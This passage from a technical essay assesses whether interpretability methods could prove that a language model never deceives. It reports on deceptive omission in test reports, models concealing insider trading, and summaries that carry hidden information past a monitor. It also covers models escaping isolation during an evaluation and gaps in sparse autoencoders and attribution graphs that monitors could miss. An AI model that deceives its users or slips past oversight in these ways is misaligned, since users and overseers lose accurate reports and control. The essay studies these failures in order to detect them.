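|---|---|---|---|
| The banker's lines | Only if fiction doesn't count as assertion | Only if fiction doesn't count as assertion | Yes |
| The wrong year | No | Yes | Yes |
| The test report | Yes | Yes | No, if the omission serves to mislead |

Only one of the outputs misleads the user about something the model had seen, and it passes the first two tests. Even a perfect guarantee of sincerity would not rule it out.

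The banker's lines also may not count as the model's own statements. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation, and they note that one could count all such roleplay as false or none of it. A formal claim has to settle in advance how to count roleplay, and the network would need some internal marker that distinguishes writing a character from addressing the user.

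Three facts about the network's internals would separate the cases. The first is whether the network represents the truth that its words contradict or omit. It does for the play and the failed test, but not for the treaty. The second is whether it treats the words as its own report to the user, which it does not do for the play. The third is whether the user's likely conclusion influences the choice of words. For the test report, this distinguishes a tactic from a habit of writing cheerful summaries.

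A feature labelled "deception" may reveal none of this. If researchers chose that label because the feature is active on passages about lying, it will probably be active while the model writes the banker's lines, which are about lying. The test report isn't about lying, so the feature may be inactive there. If reports without failures earned higher ratings in training, the network could have learned to lower the scores of words that mention a failure, without ever representing deceit. Even if the network does take the user's ignorance into account, it may use features that represent what the reader knows, which would also be active when it explains fractions to a child.

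Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deceptive behaviour to have separate mechanisms rather than a shared one. Their extreme case is a program that stores a response to every question. An observer might classify some responses as deceptive, but nothing in the stored table would distinguish those entries from the others.

### What "deliberate" would have to pick out

Olah thinks the worst-case claim becomes slightly easier if it covers only "deliberate" failures, though he finds it very unclear how to capture that distinction. The restriction excludes unintentional mistakes, such as giving the wrong year for a treaty, so nobody has to prove that a model knows everything. But it helps a proof only if "deliberate" corresponds to something an analyst can identify.

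Some researchers define deception without reference to intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as signalling that systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also avoids mentioning intent, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. These definitions suit behavioural testing but don't specify what to look for in the weights.

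Smith and colleagues instead borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. They want a detector to find only the poker player's kind of deception. If a model were fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, they would class its behavior with the opossum's.

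One way to draw this line is to see what the behaviour depends on. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls deception strategic if it is sensitive to specific rewards, incentives or instructions. This seems too broad, since a model could learn to lie by reflex whenever a prompt mentions a bonus. A stricter test is whether the behaviour depends on what the listener knows. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. In the coding example, one could tell the model that the user has already read the test log, and see whether it still omits the failure.

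Shkolnikov ran this kind of test on two models with publicly available weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used inside information and had to say whether non-public information had reached it. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Something in these networks must therefore distinguish an informed listener from an uninformed one, although the experiment doesn't locate it. The effect also depended heavily on wording: it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A proof that a model never deceives deliberately would need a threshold for how much dependence on the listener's knowledge counts as deception, and on these results the same model could pass or fail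 depending on the wording of the question.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to measure intention without giving the model any reason to lie. They asked models whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Their intention score compares a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes with its accuracy on equally hard questions whose answer is no. Their behaviour score is the probability that the model gets a hard question wrong and then gets a simpler, related one right. They accept that neither score alone proves deception, but treat high values of both as strong evidence of it. Shkolnikov objects that limited ability can also cause lopsided errors, and that an easier question puts the model in a new state, so the second answer doesn't reveal what it believed during the first. The objection seems right, because a model that often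 overlooks a missing link in a long chain would score high on both measures without trying to mislead anyone.

"Deliberate" could also mean that the deceptive aim is the model's own. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script someone else wrote. In the trading scenario, adding an explicit tactic for concealment to the prompt raised the preference for it by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with a prompt that supplied only a motive. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that traces a deceptive aim to the model itself rather than to its prompt or training. This distinction is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because the user is misled wherever the aim came from.

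Any version of the restriction leaves some misleading behaviour uncovered. If the model omits the failed test from habit, the omission is not deliberate and the guarantee permits it. Smith and colleagues accept such a gap for their own purposes, arguing that behavioural tests and ordinary training can deal with habits such as flattery, whereas a strategic deceiver might subvert those tests.

### Deception that no single pass contains

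A language model runs one pass of its network for each token it writes, using the text so far as input. Smith and colleagues observe that current models struggle to carry out complex deception without first reasoning about it in writing. The text may therefore state the aim plainly, and the pass that produces the misleading word may do little more than follow a plan already written there, so checking that pass alone would miss where the plan came from.

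Deception can also be spread across several models. Smith and colleagues discuss a system in which one model summarises a loan application and a second copy decides on the basis of the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The system learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. The first copy may have had only a reflex to word some summaries more harshly, and the second may have only responded to the tone. If so, nothing in either copy aimed to fool the monitor.

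The failed test could disappear from the report in the same way. Suppose one copy of a model runs the tests and writes a note that leaves out the failure, and another copy writes the user's report from that note. The second copy is sincere, and the first never addresses the user. The formal definitions don't yet cover this case. Ward and colleagues define intention for a single decision and leave sequences of decisions to future work, and Sahbane and colleagues use games that last one step.

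Anyone making a claim about deception therefore has to specify whether it concerns the model or the whole system. Shkolnikov makes this point about the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside systems. The prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the models, stored their state and returned the results of their actions. Shkolnikov considers the incident strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of deceptive aims in the models.

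A developer could avoid this difficulty by proving that whenever a pass receives a record of a failed test, its output to the next reader also records the failure. If this held for every pass on every input, it would hold for a chain of any length, and nobody would have to find an aim or a belief. This is a claim of form (a), and it would catch the failure that vanished from the note. Somebody would still have to define what counts as recording a failure, and the rule would cover only the kinds of fact that its author thought to include.

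## How much of a model's internal state feature dictionaries capture

An inspector with a definition of deception still needs a list of features to check against it. That list usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. After spending a significant amount of time on the seemingly cleaner approach of training models without superposition, Bricken and colleagues concluded that it would not work. Even when they removed superposition by making activations so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

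They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different token. Training a language model minimises its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the neuron is on only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours a neuron that is on in two situations.

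### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how active each entry is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is again the activation vector, wᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ a learned constant. The decoder then forms the reconstruction, x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, as before. Training adjusts the two layers together to minimise the average over many activations of

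‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty on activity counts relative to the squared error. *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty because otherwise training could shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activity sparser. The researcher chooses λ and the number of entries in advance. The loss does not depend on what the entries mean or on what the network does with x afterwards.

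The penalty also makes the recorded strengths too low. Suppose a feature has true strength s and recorded strength f, and its dictionary entry has length 1 and points in the right direction. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. In this simple case, a feature whose strength never exceeds λ/2 would have no entry.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They keep the k largest strengths for each token, set the rest to zero, and minimise only the squared error. At the same sparsity, this "TopK" design reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version. But it uses exactly k entries for every token, however simple or complicated the text, which Gao and colleagues consider probably not ideal.

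In both designs, some entries go dead, meaning they stop activating during training and waste space. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of entries die without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting each encoder vector in line with its entry's direction and adding a loss term that trains dead entries to reproduce the remaining error.

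### Four ways to score a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers mostly report some mix of four:

- **Variance explained** is 1 minus the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation.
- **Loss recovered** compares next-token losses. If the model's normal loss is L₀, its loss with x̂ in place of x is L₁, and its loss with the activations set to zero is L₂, the score is (L₂ − L₁)/(L₂ − L₀).
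- **Share interpretable** is the fraction of entries for which a person or another model can write a description that predicts when the entry is active.
- **Known concepts found** is the fraction of a prepared list of concepts for which the dictionary has an entry.

The share of interpretable entries does not measure completeness, since a dictionary with a single, perfectly understood entry would score 100%. Variance explained and loss recovered measure how much the dictionary misses, but only on average. Of the four measures, only the search for known concepts can show that a particular concept is missing, and only if researchers included it in their list.

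Loss recovered can also overstate how good a reconstruction is. It compares the reconstruction with zeroing the activations, which in the middle of a model does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeroed activations were 12, a score of 98.2% would still leave the loss 0.18 too high, which is a lot for a language model. Gao and colleagues got that score for their largest GPT-4 dictionary. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that performs as well as GPT-4 does when running on the reconstructions, which was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

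Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave the explanation "the word *stop*" a good score because it covers every case in which the entry is active, even though it also covers many in which the entry is inactive. Labels can also be too narrow. One entry was named after the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge appears in its strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the entry is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Inspecting only an entry's strongest examples therefore leaves most of its activity unchecked.

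### What the last one per cent can hold

If a dictionary explains 99% of the variance in a model's activations, the error vector is typically a tenth as long as the activation (measured from the mean), because variance scales with squared length and √0.01 = 0.1. If 50 equally strong features are active at right angles to one another, each is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 times as long as the activation. The error on a typical token is then about 70% as long as one active feature.

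The harm an error of that size can do depends on its direction. Suppose a later layer reads the activations along a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. A randomly pointing error typically has a component along that direction of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length, while an error pointing exactly along it contributes its full length. Someone interested in average performance can treat the error as small noise, but someone proving a claim about every input has to allow for an effect 64 times as large.

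Rare features are a worse problem, because missing them barely changes the variance explained. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, missing it lowers the variance explained by roughly a billionth, even if it accounts for the whole activation when it is active. The feature appears about ten times in ten billion tokens of training data, and an autoencoder would have to learn a direction with thousands of coordinates from those ten examples.

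If training did produce a good dictionary entry for a very rare feature, researchers might not recognise it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI counted an entry as dead if it was not active over 10 million tokens. A good entry for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 99% chance of being inactive over a sample of that size, so a training procedure that recycles dead entries could well recycle it.

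### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) describes three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. At 65%, the error vector would be about 59% as long as the activation. Roughly 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary were dead, as were 65% of those in the largest, leaving about 12 million live ones in the largest.

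Many of these entries are convincing. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero. When the researchers forced it to be strongly active while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message that the code would not have caused. This is good evidence that entries can correspond to something the model uses, but it doesn't measure how many others are missing.

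Researchers looked for gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet's feature dictionaries by giving the model prompts that named a concept. They took the five most active features at the last token, had Sonnet describe what each responds to, and asked a human rater whether any description specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers then ran the same search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

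A concept became more likely than not to have an entry once its frequency reached a threshold slightly below one over the number of live entries. A dictionary with about 12 million live entries therefore tends to include concepts that appear at least roughly once in 12 million words. By the same pattern, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion live entries.

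The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the data would have to grow in proportion to the entries if each feature has to appear a fixed number of times. Going from 12 million live entries to a billion, a factor of 83, would then multiply the compute by about 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for GPT-4 grew more slowly, as the number of entries to the power 0.65. At that rate, the compute would grow by a factor of about 1,500, but they warn that the trend must eventually break down because the number of training tokens per entry would approach zero.

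A feature dictionary can capture a concept without having a separate entry for it. For example, a dictionary with no entry for New York City might still have entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify it. This doesn't hurt reconstruction, but it is a problem for an enumerative argument, because an inspector who checks entries one at a time would approve both without considering what they represent together.

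*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that its researchers did not believe they had found nearly all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would have taken much more computation than training the model itself. The researchers also suspected that some features are spread over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of them.

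The text used to train the dictionaries included no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so the dictionaries may lack entries for features involved in an assistant's deception. Encouragingly, some entries were also active on images of the same things they represented in text, even though the training data contained no images. An entry can therefore keep its meaning on very unfamiliar inputs, but a feature that occurs only in images could still have no entry.

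### GPT-4 and the floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text. They cut the text into pieces of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to show the most interesting behaviour. Anything that depends on a long conversation would be absent from the data.

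Gao and colleagues also searched for known concepts, more mechanically than Anthropic did. They assembled 61 sets of labelled examples, on matters such as sentiment or the language of a text, and measured how well the best single dictionary entry predicted each label. Larger dictionaries generally predicted the labels better. They note that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and they found that many randomly chosen activations of their GPT-4 entries did not fit a single clear meaning.

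Smaller dictionaries let them estimate what further growth would bring. They fitted a formula to the error of dictionaries with n entries, of which k are active on each token. One part of the formula shrinks as n grows. The other depends only on k:

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 128 this comes to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues express errors as a fraction of the error from always guessing the mean activation, so their fit implies that about 18% of the variance would stay unexplained however large the dictionary became. Extrapolating the curve that far is not very reliable, and allowing more active entries lowers the floor, but including a floor made the formula fit substantially better. They had not been sure there would be a floor, and they suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structure that a short sum of directions can't capture.

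They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a given k, and that adding entries reduces the error less for those models. Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024 and GPT-4 a year earlier, so on this trend the most capable models of 2026 would be harder for dictionaries to capture.

### What is in the remainder

If the error consisted only of rare features missing from the dictionary, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on publicly available dictionaries for two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which range from 2 to 9 billion weights. They collected about 247,000 activations and measured how much of each error vector they could predict from the activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation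 by a fixed table of numbers.

The predictable share of the error's variance ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was even easier to predict. Large and small dictionaries also had high error on the same tokens, so a developer can't expect adding entries to make the error more even across tokens.

The part of the error that no linear map could predict is more worrying than the rest. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active entries held fixed, while in other layers it fell a little. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part does not consist mainly of features that a bigger dictionary would learn. A second autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linearly predictable part, and its entries were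 about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences support the suspicion but do not confirm it.

A poor encoder could also have left variance unexplained by assigning the wrong strengths to the right directions. Engels and colleagues kept the directions of existing dictionaries and used a slower, more careful procedure to choose the strengths. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the non-linear part hardly changed.

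The model uses what the dictionary leaves out, so an inspector cannot dismiss it as noise. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the running model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Splitting and absorption

Even for the share of activations that dictionaries reconstruct, the list of features depends on the dictionary's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the number of entries a poor guide to the number of features. The larger dictionaries also contained entries with no counterpart in the smallest, including a group about earthquakes.

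A subtler fault, called absorption, occurs when one feature implies another. A dictionary entry then seems to track a concept but fails to activate on some examples of it. Let *a* and *e* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *a* represents "animal" and *e* represents what is specific to elephants. Text about dogs gives the activation *a*, and text about elephants gives *a* + *e*.

As with the red square, one entry for the whole vector incurs a lower penalty than two separate ones, so training favours an elephant entry that points along *a* + *e*. The animal entry must then be inactive for elephants, which it can be if its encoder computes ReLU(*a* · x − *e* · x). This gives 1 for dogs and 1 − 1 = 0 for elephants. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases and the penalty is lower, so the loss is lower when the "animal" entry is inactive for elephants.

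If the general entry were "request for a dangerous chemical" and the absorbed case were a particular nerve agent, an inspector could test the entry on dozens of other chemicals, find that it works, and wrongly rely on it to detect requests for the nerve agent. The inspector might also miss the nerve agent's own entry because it is so rare.

Peng and colleagues cite a paper on absorption and a proposed remedy, Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which aim to learn features at several levels of generality. According to the title of another paper they cite, an incorrect L0 (the number of active entries) leads to incorrect features. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so anyone training a dictionary has to guess it.

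*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, a tendency to flatter and a willingness to hide mistakes might appear together in every training example and occur separately only when the model is in use.

### Two dictionaries from the same data

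If a feature dictionary described the network itself, training it twice should produce much the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the features differed between runs across three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders reconstruct activations better than the older ReLU design, but their features were less consistent between runs, even at equal sparsity.

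The 70% agreement that Peng and colleagues found doesn't directly conflict with this, because they studied embedding models and compared dictionaries of different sizes rather than dictionaries trained from different random starts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", which suggests that dictionaries with good scores may still learn different features.

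Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. By the same method, if each run drew 131,000 features at random from a fixed population and 30% appeared in both, the population would be about 131,000/0.3, or 437,000. This figure is too low because common features are more likely to appear in both runs. The calculation also assumes that the entries are real features. If they are instead arbitrary ways of dividing up the space, there is no fixed population to count. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this latter view, and recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

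Even if two dictionaries contained exactly the same features, that would not prove they were complete, because dictionaries of the same size trained on the same text would tend to miss the same rare features.

### Could anyone show that a list is complete?

If "complete" only means that a dictionary's entries can rebuild every activation, a complete dictionary is trivial to construct. An activation is a list of d numbers, so a dictionary with two entries per position, one for positive values and one for negative, can rebuild any activation exactly, but it only restates those numbers and explains nothing. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation explains just as little.

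To support a safety guarantee, a feature dictionary has to capture all but a negligible part of the model's internal state on every input the guarantee covers. Each feature's label also has to be accurate on all of those inputs, and the rest of the network has to use these features rather than another division of the same space. Nobody has shown even the first of these properties for a language model, and Sharkey and colleagues say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

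Researchers can test feature dictionaries on networks whose features they already know. Networks trained on board games are useful for this because the position on the board can be checked. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a transformer trained on Othello. Newer designs may well do better, but even a perfect score on Othello would be only indirect evidence about a language model, because its features are not known in advance.

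A developer could also run the finished dictionary on fresh text and check for large errors. If n independent tokens produced none, the developer could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of 3, that large errors occur on fewer than about 3/n of tokens. This is a legitimate claim of form (c), but like any test, it depends on the fresh text resembling real use, and even a billion tokens without a large error would still allow a rate of about three per billion. The test would also miss absorption, because absorption causes no error.

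Peng and colleagues proved that under certain conditions only one short list fits. Those conditions concern every combination of features that can occur, so checking them for a language model would require knowing how its activations behave across all inputs, which is what the dictionary was supposed to reveal.

It may be more realistic to accept an incomplete list of features and prove that whatever is missing can't change the answer. This would require finding the largest remainder that any input in the set can produce, then tracing its effect through every later layer. The average error on a sample of text doesn't establish that maximum, so the bound would have to come from the network's weights.

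## How much of a model's computation has been traced

Bounding the effect of a missing feature requires tracing how features act on one another, which a feature dictionary doesn't record. A feature that represents what the reader knows could help a model explain something or deceive the reader, depending on what activates the feature and what it activates.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a model's computation. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. The Anthropic researchers applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

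### From a prompt to a graph

The first step is to replace the parts of the model that are hardest to read. An MLP layer passes its input through thousands of neurons, each with a non-linear step, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a long list of features, few of which are active at once. But it predicts what the MLP layers will output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer m is

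ŷ_m = Σ a_i d_i,m

where the sum runs over all features that read at layer m or earlier, a_i is how active feature i is, and d_i,m is the vector it writes to layer m.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better.

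A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers next adjust it to the prompt in two steps. First, they run the original model on the prompt, record how strongly each position attends to the others and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations, and hold both fixed. Then they add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.

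The adjusted copy reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, but only because the error terms force it to. The match is therefore not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

With attention fixed, everything between two features is multiplication by constants and addition. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

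A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every direct route from what s writes to what t reads. The contributions to t sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it activates. If that input is 5 and error terms supply 2 of it, 40% of the input has no explanation. The error terms themselves have no incoming connections, so any path traced backwards stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The last step is to prune it by estimating each node's influence on the output through all paths and dropping the nodes with the least. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

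Haiku's graph for the sum 36 + 59 shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the rough size of the answer, which combine to give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the activity of features for a number ending in 6. Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph's structure was about right, but the graph was not precise enough to predict every answer.

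### What the graphs leave out

The Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The examples it published are successes, and even these describe only part of the computation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for generating these graphs for public models, likewise says that they "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

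The largest omission is attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it contained nothing about how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct. They call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind. The graphs could also fail to explain why a model left a failed test out of a report, since that may depend on which lines of the test log the model attends to.

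Kamath and colleagues later attributed attention to pairs of features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this work made progress but does not usually give simple circuits, because models spread attention behaviour over several heads.

Graphs also omit inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If a name activates the familiar-name features but Haiku has little information about the person, it may give an invented answer because the "can't answer" features are off. The graph of that answer won't show the suppressed features unless a researcher already suspects them and adds them. A graph would likewise omit a "mention the failure" feature that another feature had suppressed.

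Coverage can be lowest on the prompts that matter most for safety. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term. Attackers often write prompts that look nothing like the ordinary text the transcoder was trained on.

The steps a graph does show may still differ from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in both the adjusted copy and the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a transcoder with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's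 and could fail badly on other inputs.

### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph supports a statement about one prompt. A thousand graphs would cover a sample of a thousand prompts, with the usual limits of testing. Researchers also cannot assume that a mechanism uses the same features each time. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

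A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so they could provide information about its behavior across all prompts, which a sample can't. For any two features, multiplying what the first writes by what the second reads gives a fixed number, called a virtual weight, which measures the direct connection between them, excluding routes through attention.

Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of most connections between features when they restricted the inputs to simple addition. They took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Among these, a feature for "6 + 9" feeds features for answers ending in 5, for instance. But when they examined a feature that promotes the names of games, this time without restricting the inputs, many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

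*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains such connections as a result of superposition. In the pentagon network described earlier, each of the five features needs only one connection, to its own output. But the network connects every feature to every output, which makes 25 connections, and the strength of each is the dot product of the two features' directions. The five connections from a feature to its own output equal 1. The other twenty, again about 0.31 or −0.81, are interference weights.

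A cut-off at 0.9 would separate useful weights from interference weights in the pentagon, but size doesn't reliably distinguish them in general. Olah and colleagues built a network that represents 128 features in 16 dimensions and computes something less trivial, and its useful and interference weights overlap in size. They see signs of the same overlap in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied.

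A more principled way to separate them is to compare each weight with the ideal weight that the network approximates. Another is to remove one connection at a time and measure whether the network's loss gets worse. Both require far too much computation for a large model. Haiku's 30 million features form about 900 trillion ordered pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a dictionary may eventually need billions of features.

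Ameisen and colleagues use a filter that needs less computation and gives more weight to connections between features that are often active together. It made the game feature's connections much easier to understand. However, it depends on a sample of text, and it misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the filter scores their connection at zero, however strong it is. A search for a mechanism that suppresses honest reports would need to find this kind of connection.

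Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the fundamental obstacle to reading a model's circuits across all inputs. They make this suggestion in an informal note and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

### What interference does to claims of form (d)

Because of interference, a developer making a claim of form (d) can't require the influence to be exactly zero. They could instead claim that deception features have no *useful* connection to what an assistant tells its user about its own actions. This is more plausible, but it doesn't establish what the other connections can do.

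Olah and colleagues think alignment research can quite likely ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced. They reason that these weights don't help the model and may make its predictions worse. This argument works reasonably well for a claim about deliberate deception, since a mechanism that training had built to deceive people should have useful weights. It gives little support to a claim that no input can produce a harmful answer, because an attacker can exploit a connection whether or not it has a function. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong.

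A rough calculation shows how much the attacker might gain. Suppose 235 features are active at strength 1, and each has a stray connection of size 0.02 to the same target. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.02 × √235 ≈ 0.3. If every sign is the same, it is 0.02 × 235 = 4.7. Ordinary text will mostly stay near the smaller total, but a proof about every input has to allow for the larger one unless it shows that those features are never active together.

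### Taking the weights apart

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by starting from the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that sum to the original, chosen so that each input needs as few of them as possible. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical because it needed too much compute and was sensitive to settings. Their replacement needed less compute and was more stable, but they demonstrated it only on models slightly larger than the earlier method could handle.

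The method reached a complete language model in April 2026, although a small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. Δ is the part the pieces don't cover. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each token.

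A piece counts as unimportant only if removing all or part of it, alone or with any combination of other unimportant pieces, barely changes the output. Combinations matter because two pieces can push an answer in opposite directions with equal force. Removing either one changes the answer but removing both does not, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count them as unimportant. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones together with "adversarial" ones, which an optimiser selects to change the output as much as it can.

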